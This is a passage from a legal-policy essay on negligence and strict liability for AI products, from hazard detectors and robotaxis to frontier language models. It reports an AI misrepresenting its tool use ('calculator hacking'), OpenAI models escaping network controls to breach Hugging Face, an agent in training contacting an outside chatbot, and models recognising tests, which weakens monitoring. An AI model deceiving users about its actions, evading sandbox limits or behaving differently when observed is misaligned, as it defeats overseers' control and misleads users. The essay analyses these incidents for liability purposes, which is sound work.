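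Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to adopt a similar doctrine for general-purpose models. A claimant would reach the jury by showing that a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, or that it violated a clear safety expectation. One of his reasons is that injured people may struggle to find independent experts, since many who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. His rule suits a chatbot that encourages suicide much better than a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog, because few people have a clear expectation of how well a camera should detect pedestrians in fog.

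### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, argued in July 2026 that the 1998 Restatement handles AI malfunctions badly. On his reading, it treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to fire in response to certain physical triggers. An airbag that follows its specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers give AI safety systems goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended result is then safety, so every accident the system was supposed to prevent counts as a malfunction, and the maker is strictly liable however good the design.

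Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax because it falls on companies that add safety features. In the example, a vehicle maker that installs the detector cuts injuries from 500 to 100 and pays $50 million for the rest. A rival that doesn't install it might pay nothing for its 500 injuries, unless a court holds that omitting the detector was itself a defect.

He proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, a kind of warranty against products that perform more dangerously than consumers expect. If the company adequately warns that the detector sometimes misses hazards, consumers will not expect perfection, and a single miss is not necessarily a malfunction.

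The argument depends on treating the developer's goal as its design, which courts need not do. A company that ships a detector with a measured miss rate has made the misses part of its plan, and training the detector involves deciding how heavily to penalize misses and false alarms. Geistfeld's worry is more realistic for companies whose specifications require perfection, as Honda's did for false stops. Even then, the malfunction doctrine only permits a jury to infer a defect, so the "tax" would often be less than the full $50 million.

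The history of section 402A is also disputed. According to Pushaw, the legal historian George Priest concluded that the drafters meant only to make it easier to recover for manufacturing defects, while Geistfeld relies on newer work by Michael Green. The dispute may matter little to a state court that has applied the section to designs for decades.

Masterman and Viscusi found that courts in most of the states that had used the consumer expectations test could not apply it predictably. They consider it poorly suited to complex products and to markets where consumers differ widely. A warning might help by giving everyone the same information, but a driver could not tell from "this detector may miss hazards" what to expect in fog. In 2017, Geistfeld proposed a better form of disclosure, in which makers of self-driving cars would publish the annual insurance premium for the risk. Buyers could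 compare premiums, but could not learn from them where the errors fall.

Bystanders pose a harder problem because they have no chance to read the warning or refuse the risk. If a warning to the buyer lowers the level of safety a pedestrian can demand, the company and its customer have decided the pedestrian's rights between themselves. A court could avoid this by asking what the public expects rather than what the buyer expects, but then the warning would protect the company much less.

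Some scholars would accept the liability costs that Geistfeld calls a tax. Keating favors enterprise liability, and Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that, under certain conditions, it can improve deterrence, spread risk more fairly and encourage safer technology. Logue would introduce it through a federal compensation scheme modeled on workers' compensation, though he does not favor it for financial and legal AI. The example supports his claim about safer technology. If the only available sensor catches 60 percent of the misses, a company that owes nothing for the remaining injuries gains nothing from developing a cheaper version, while a company that pays for every injury would save $2.5 million a year by inventing one that costs $25 million.

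In an earlier paper, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld replies that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra cost of insuring them. Suppose each dollar of compensation costs $1.50 to deliver through lawsuits. If no sensor can reduce the misses, buyers would pay $75 million in higher prices for $50 million of cover, which they might get more cheaply from an ordinary insurer. This objection is good when the injured people are the buyers, but much weaker when they are pedestrians, who pay none of the higher price. Logue's scheme would also avoid most lawsuits. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms.

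### The choice of baseline

As in the hip cases, whether one miss in 10,000 is good or bad depends on the comparison. Suppose drivers alone miss one hazard in 2,000, the detector's previous version missed one in 5,000, and the best rival misses one in 50,000. Over the same 50 million hazards, the number of injuries would be:

- 500 with drivers alone
- 200 with the previous version
- 100 with the current detector
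- 20 with the best rival

The company will choose one of the first two comparisons and the claimant the last.

Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* uses a real accident to show why the choice of standard matters. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. A human driver would probably not have seen her in time. The car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled automatic braking, and the operator behind the wheel was watching television on her phone. The car was arguably no worse than a human driver, but it fell short of what it could feasibly have done, because automatic braking would have saved her. Uber settled quickly with her relatives, so no court decided which standard applied.

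American design law mostly supports the second comparison, since it compares the product with a better version of it, not with having no such product. Marchant and Bazzi warn that because an automated car can avoid so many kinds of collision, a lawyer could argue after almost any crash that it should have avoided that one too. Makers might then face more liability even as accidents fall, which could delay cars that would save lives. That delay would be a real harm, but the claimant still has to show that the better response was feasible and would not have caused other crashes.

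The previous version is a weak standard but useful evidence. Suppose the update that cut misses from 10,000 to 5,000 a year introduced 500 new ones, in situations the old version handled correctly. Someone hurt in one of those 500 can prove by replaying the incident that the old software would have stopped. The old version still fails as an alternative design, because it would injure twice as many people overall. The claimant should instead propose running both versions together and stopping if either detects a hazard. That would prevent ten injuries a year, worth $5 million, and the company already owns the software. The main drawbacks would be the extra computing and the old version's false alarms.

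### Judging the whole fleet

In 2017 Geistfeld proposed judging a self-driving car's software by the overall safety record of the fleet that runs it. As NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* summarizes it, the maker may avoid liability if fleet data show that the vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. He meant the rule to cover crashes in which a properly tested system works as designed. The maker would still have to warn buyers of the remaining risk and would remain strictly liable for malfunctions, including programming errors.

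Under this rule, the detector passes if there are no more than 250 injuries, half the number with drivers alone. The company passes easily with 100, but it would also pass if it had left out the second sensor, which prevents 99 of those 100 injuries and is worth $7 million a year more than it costs. Once the fleet is twice as safe as people, the rule gives the maker no legal reason to add another inexpensive safeguard. A court that requires an alternative design would find for the claimant on the same facts. Casey rejects blanket protection of this kind as "fatally flawed".

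The rule also needs good data, and only one company has published much of it. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles. Its rivals do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates or tell whether Waymo is the best available.

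Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, had to build their own comparison with human drivers because people don't report about half of all crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which they thought possible in 22 percent of cases. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The judgments were subjective, and the human figures included every kind of vehicle at all times of day. The institute's figure for injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to Axios.

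These results make Waymo roughly three, five or 17 times as safe as human drivers, depending on which crashes one counts. All three figures satisfy Geistfeld's rule. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by relatives of people killed or hurt in traffic, proposed a stricter target of ten times safer, which Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* discusses. Waymo would meet that target on serious injuries but miss it on both of the institute's measures. Under the group's plan, described in Streetsblog SF's *Driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives* (2026), regulators would certify vehicles in stages, as they do aircraft, and could suspend a fleet whose record fell short. Certification would be a condition for operating at full scale and would not necessarily protect the company from being sued.

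Proving even a modest target before sale is difficult if the harm is rare. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites RAND's 2016 calculation that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety. The detector company has an easier task because it can count misses instead of injuries. If it tested its detector on about 12,000 hazards without a miss, it could show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses no more than one hazard in 4,000, half the drivers' rate. If the detector missed one or two, the company would have to test it on more hazards.

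Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, has a more fundamental objection. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The average would improve enormously, but almost nobody would accept the result. He adds that each software update can make past data a poor guide to the future.

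A less extreme version could easily happen with the detector. Suppose 500,000 of the 50 million hazards are road workers bending down, and the detector misses 2,000 of them. The detector is still five times as safe as drivers overall, but drivers alone would miss only 250 of those workers, so it is eight times as dangerous for the workers. Geistfeld's rule would protect the company, while a court examining this particular failure would ask why the company had not trained the model on pictures of people bending down.

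Koopman would replace the single average with several minimum requirements, all of which a product would have to meet, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. Koopman and Widen add compliance with industry safety standards and avoiding driving that would be negligent in a person. These requirements suit lawsuits better than a fleet average does, since a claimant sues over one particular kind of accident. The company could still use its fleet record to show that a proposed fix would cause more injuries than it prevented. In the road workers' case, it would first have to test the fix, and if retraining removed most of the 2,000 misses without adding others, a good average would be a weak defense.

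## What the standards mean for releasing frontier models

A hazard detector performs one task, so a court can ask how often it fails at that task and whom the failures hurt. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer sells the same model for drafting letters, answering medical questions, writing software and operating other programs, and the model's error rate differs across these uses.

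### One model, many uses

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that developers cannot anticipate how people will use their models and may not want to bear risks they cannot quantify. They suggest that developers and users divide the liability by contract, once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable for what. Such a contract could work between a developer and a hospital, but the hospital's patients have not signed it. According to Lawfare, a company's general duty to take reasonable care does not come from contract, and the company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

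A developer that runs the model on its own servers will also struggle to call a common use unforeseeable if, for example, its traffic already contains millions of questions about drug doses. It has a stronger defense when another business has built a product on the model and chosen the instructions and safeguards. The developer then resembles a component supplier and can blame that business, much as Omnilert may blame the company that installed its cameras.

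Frontier models can cause harm before anyone sells them. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible. With no product on the market, a claim by Hugging Face would presumably have to rest on negligence. Ramakrishnan lists such internal use among the activities that product liability has trouble covering.

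### What a developer can measure before release

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Many of the tests use prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The results of these tests are therefore weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, as are OpenAI's figures for conversations about suicide.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such results predict what happens after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the tools the model had used. After release, the team applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

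In 13 cases where the real frequency of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the usual tests, which use hard prompts, correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only seven times, about as often as chance. The simulation was right 12 times. A developer that cites better scores on hard prompts in its defense is therefore offering weak evidence that its users became safer.

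The simulation's forecasts also had large errors. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between their test setup and the live product, and suspect a flaw they have since corrected.

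Unlike the company selling the hazard detector, which knew the miss rate before sale, a frontier developer has only a forecast, which may be wrong by a factor of 20. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong does not prove carelessness. But once the developer has real figures, a court could reasonably ask how quickly it responded, because it still operates the model and can usually alter it.

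None of these figures is an injury rate, because a model that falsely reports having searched may still give the right answer. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on the models, so it provides no evidence about a tool used in a hospital. The rates changed while a single model was on sale, often by more than they changed between models. OpenAI was adjusting the product's instructions during that time, which makes it hard to interpret the changes or to determine "the error rate at the time of sale."

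Models can also recognize tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will understate its failure rate. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified 99 to 100 percent of the traditional tests and mistook about 5 percent of the real conversations for tests. Simulated conversations looked almost as natural to it as real ones, which is a good reason to prefer them to traditional tests.

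Rare failures may not appear in simulated conversations. If something goes badly wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing an example. It takes about 30 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A product with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

### Safeguards a claimant could propose

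The easiest proposals to defend would not change the model itself. A claimant could say that the model should have declined to answer when it was unsure, or that the developer should have restricted the most dangerous uses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI already limits some of its strongest capabilities to vetted specialists through programs called Daybreak, for defending computer systems, and Rosalind, for the life sciences. Someone injured by a criminal who misused an unrestricted model could cite these programs much as the Mercers cited the combination smoke detector that BRK already sold. The developer would reply that vetting shuts out students and small laboratories, and that it cannot vet everyone who wants help with ordinary code.

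When a model acts on its own, a person can approve its actions before they take effect. But a single task can involve hundreds of steps. If a user spends ten seconds on each of 300 steps, approval takes 50 minutes, and the user soon starts clicking "yes" out of habit. Asking only about consequential steps, such as deleting files or sending money, might leave six decisions and take a minute, but the software that picks out those steps will sometimes miss one. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to run a tool that assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user. If an agent deleted a customer's files, the customer would want to know whether the version they bought had the same protection turned on by default.

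The developer could also release the model in stages. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI let its staff use a model designed for very long tasks, and that monitoring revealed behavior the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused the model and later restored limited access. This is good evidence that staged release reveals problems while few people are exposed to them. But employees are not typical users. They don't include young teenagers, and they are unlikely to encounter a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

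Delay is the least targeted option. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after the July break-in. A claimant who argues only that the developer should have waited is close to arguing that it should not have sold the model, and that kind of argument failed when James Parish made it about trampolines. The argument is stronger if the claimant can show what the developer would have finished in the meantime. For example, three more months of work might have produced a particular filter, and the model with that filter is an alternative design.

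### A second model as the checker

A second language model could check the first one's answers, which is often the cheapest cross-check to add. It is less useful if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four choices, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models'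 mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself.

The 60 percent figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so a checker can miss a smaller share of all errors. Suppose one model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model gets 10 of those 20 wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer to six of those 10, a system that compares their answers misses six errors and catches 14. If the second model also gets 20 questions wrong that the first got right, the system raises 20 false alarms, so 34 answers need review. For drug doses, preventing more than two-thirds of the errors could be well worth 34 reviews.

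An expert would have to measure these numbers on the task at issue, since results from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to long medical conversations. A claimant could avoid some of the problem by proposing a checker that works differently from the model, such as a program that looks up the maximum dose in a pharmacy database. That program was not trained on the same text as the model, just as radar does not depend on a camera image.

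### Weighing one use or the whole model

A developer would like the jury to weigh everything its model does. Whether the jury does so can decide the case, as this invented example shows. People ask the model 20 million questions a year about drug doses. It gets one in 1,000 wrong, and one wrong answer in 100 injures someone, causing 200 injuries a year at a cost of $250,000 each.

| Use | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm | Balance |
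|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | $1,000 million | $1 million | $999 million |
| Drug doses | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million |
| Both | $1,020 million | $51 million | $969 million |

The model as a whole looks excellent, although its answers about doses do more harm than good. Under Owen's micro-balancing, the value of drafting and editing would matter only if adding the missing safeguard interfered with them. A developer that could have sent dose questions to a pharmacy database should not be able to defend that omission by citing the letters its model has improved.

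If people would otherwise guess their doses and suffer $60 million of harm, the developer can fairly argue that the model's answers improve on that baseline, even with 200 injuries. It can also object that a lawyer could divide the uses ever more finely until one looked bad, such as dose questions from tired people after midnight. A sensible limit would be to treat a use separately only if the developer could have recognized it and handled it differently. This limit fits the alternative-design requirement, because a restriction nobody could apply is not feasible.

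### What a safer later version proves

Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time of a trial the defendant will probably be selling a better one. The newer model can help show what was feasible, though it does not by itself prove that the old model was defective. How strong this evidence is depends on what made the newer model safer.

If the developer added a filter that works equally well with the old model, the new version is strong evidence that a safer design was possible earlier. An expert could attach the filter to the old model and replay the conversation that caused the harm. If the improvement came from more training with familiar methods, the developer's research records should show whether it could have done the work earlier. If the improvement required a much more capable model, the new version proves little about what was possible a year before.

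The release date can also be misleading about when a safer model existed. OpenAI's models go through research and staff use before public release, so the company may have had a safer model while it was still selling the one that caused the harm. But an unfinished model has not passed its safety reviews, and a court that, like Germany's, counts only designs ready for series production would probably reject it as an alternative.

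The newer model is not safer in every respect either. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it could not have affected users of earlier GPT-5 models. A claimant is therefore better off proposing only the change that helped, rather than the whole new model.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot although it was not supposed to have internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the incident had hurt anyone, the new system would have been good evidence that a faster stop was feasible, since it seems to have required engineering and not new science. OpenAI had also had a warning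 in July, though it could answer that the 11 weeks between the warning and the incident were not long to rebuild its research systems. It could add that much of the delay may have come from people deciding what to do, which a faster system would not fix.

### Whether testing creates liability

If a developer never looks for a flaw, there is no test report for a claimant to find. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of tort law, because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and the public depends heavily on developers to discover them.

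The law usually deals with companies that avoid testing through constructive knowledge, which means it treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company would have found out. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it would cost $20 million. A developer that tests spends an average of $3 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying for the fix. A developer that doesn't test causes an average of $20 million of harm, and has to pay for it if the injured people prove that it should have known about the flaw. Testing is cheaper if they can prove this more than 15 percent of the time.

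The answer fails if nobody can fix the flaw. The test then costs $1 million and produces a document that claimants can use to argue that the developer should have warned them or withheld the model, so a developer that cared only about liability would rather not know about the flaw. The incentive to avoid testing is therefore strongest for residual errors, where the public most needs a warning.

Constructive knowledge also depends on whether a court can say what a reasonable test would have found. Claimants get a little help from Williams and colleagues, who report that their method would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. The method needs only old conversations and a copy of the new model. Even a developer with few customers could use it, because the team got less precise but still useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.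 But calculator hacking is only one, fairly common misbehavior, and the team knew about it before testing whether the method would find it. An outsider can hardly prove what a developer should have tested when the danger is one that nobody has yet imagined.

Strict liability removes part of the problem. The developer is liable whether or not it knew about the error rate, so a test report does less to weaken its defense. Its logs can still help claimants, who must prove that the model caused their injury.

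Duties to keep and disclose records, like those in the EU's directive and the Future of Life Institute's model bill, stop a developer from discarding bad results but do not specify which tests to run. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a system of safety documentation for frontier developers that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care. A panel described in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggested, among other measures, safe harbors, which protect a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, such as running certain tests and reporting the results. This would reward testing directly, but if the conditions are too easy, a developer could earn protection with tests it knows its model will pass.

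### Harm larger than the developer's assets

In theory, the Hand formula is easy to apply to a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 each year that a model contributes to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removes the danger for $20 million a year costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the formula.

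The developer could not pay the full damages. If its assets are worth $50 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It saves $15 million a year by leaving out the safeguard, even if it is certain to lose in court after a disaster. Insurance does not easily close this gap. Insurers can spread the risk of many separate car crashes, but one flaw in a widely used model could injure thousands of their customers on the same day.

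Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues for strict liability and much wider use of punitive damages. Courts would charge developers for the risk of catastrophe in smaller cases, where developers can afford to pay. In the example, the developer escapes liability for $95 million of the expected harm each year. If the same weakness also causes one smaller accident a year, costing $5 million, a court could add $95 million in punitive damages to the $5 million award. The developer would then face the full $100 million and would buy the safeguard.

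Punitive damages of that size would be 19 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards significantly above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Weil acknowledges that his proposals are controversial, but says most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that legislators would ever adopt his proposals.

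Chen et al. support part of this approach. In their economic model of AI products, making companies pay more than the actual cost of ordinary losses can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it slows research. But for research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

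If no safeguard exists, product liability helps even less, because a frontier model is too useful for a court to treat like the exploding cigar. A risk limit set in advance, as in aviation, could keep the model off the market, but someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster, which is much harder for a language model than for a system of sensors and valves.

### Negligence or strict liability

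Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing frontier developers, partly because a developer receives only part of its model's benefits. Suppose a model brings society $100 million of benefits and causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent, and the developer earns $20 million from it. Releasing the model is worthwhile for society, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and might not release it. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it took reasonable care.

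He qualifies his defense. He would extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. He also thinks no change to tort law would be enough, and calls for regulation in which the government or neutral experts make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks.

Weil thinks the need to prove negligence is one of the two main faults of current law. His objection is strongest for residual errors, because someone injured by a mistake that nobody could have prevented gets nothing, however much the developer earned. A supporter of strict liability can answer Ramakrishnan's point about benefits by saying that a government could subsidize valuable models openly, without leaving injured people to bear the cost. But governments rarely design subsidies that precisely.

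Geistfeld's objection that strict liability makes compensation too expensive is especially relevant to frontier models because many of their users pay little or nothing. A developer liable for every error could raise prices or end free access, and users would lose services they might have preferred to keep despite the risk.

According to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are both reporters for the institute's AI project. The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage. Given what the two have written, it seems unlikely to recommend making developers pay for every error.

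Developers already have reason to be careful. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND guide for developers and policymakers, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warn that a developer that does not adopt the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase its exposure to liability. They add that nobody knows how courts will treat harm from other people's misuse of a model, and that states may differ. On this analysis, one developer's new safeguard can raise the standard for its rivals, since claimants can point to it as proof of what was feasible.

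In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would leave the matter to such general rules. He argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench large companies, go out of date and discourage experiments, while judges can adapt old principles case by case. The argument is persuasive for wrong doses and deleted files, which will give courts plenty of cases to learn from. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the first case would come too late to prevent the harm.

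### A safety case in court

The best record of what a developer knew may be the safety case it wrote to justify its own decision. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and other dangerous industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

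OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company applies its safeguards in research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests, and monitoring.

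Such a document could help the developer a good deal in a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care behind it. If the document shows that engineers considered a second checker, tested it and rejected it because it blocked too many good answers, the developer has the start of a risk-utility defense. A document written before the accident is also more credible than testimony from an expert hired afterward.

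The claimant's lawyer would search the same file for admissions. OpenAI wrote in November that it cannot yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research, so it keeps the models isolated. At public release, where isolation is no longer practical, it relies more on that training. The lawyer would ask why OpenAI relied more on training to protect customers after finding it insufficient in the laboratory. OpenAI could answer that a released model has gone through safety training and reviews that a research model has not, and that filters and monitoring remain in place. The jury would need the test results to judge whether that answer was true.

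A court would also ask whether the company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it assesses severe risks under California and EU law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. A missing assessment does not make a model defective. The claimant would have to show that the assessment would have led to a safeguard that would have prevented the injury.

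A safety case that only the developer has examined deserves less weight, because the developer chose the evidence. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate OpenAI's safety, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders without full access could still check a safety case that contained forecasts. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their expected failure rates before release and the observed rates afterward. If a developer forecasts two failures per 100,000 replies and finds 35, experts and courts can ask what caused the difference and how the developer responded.
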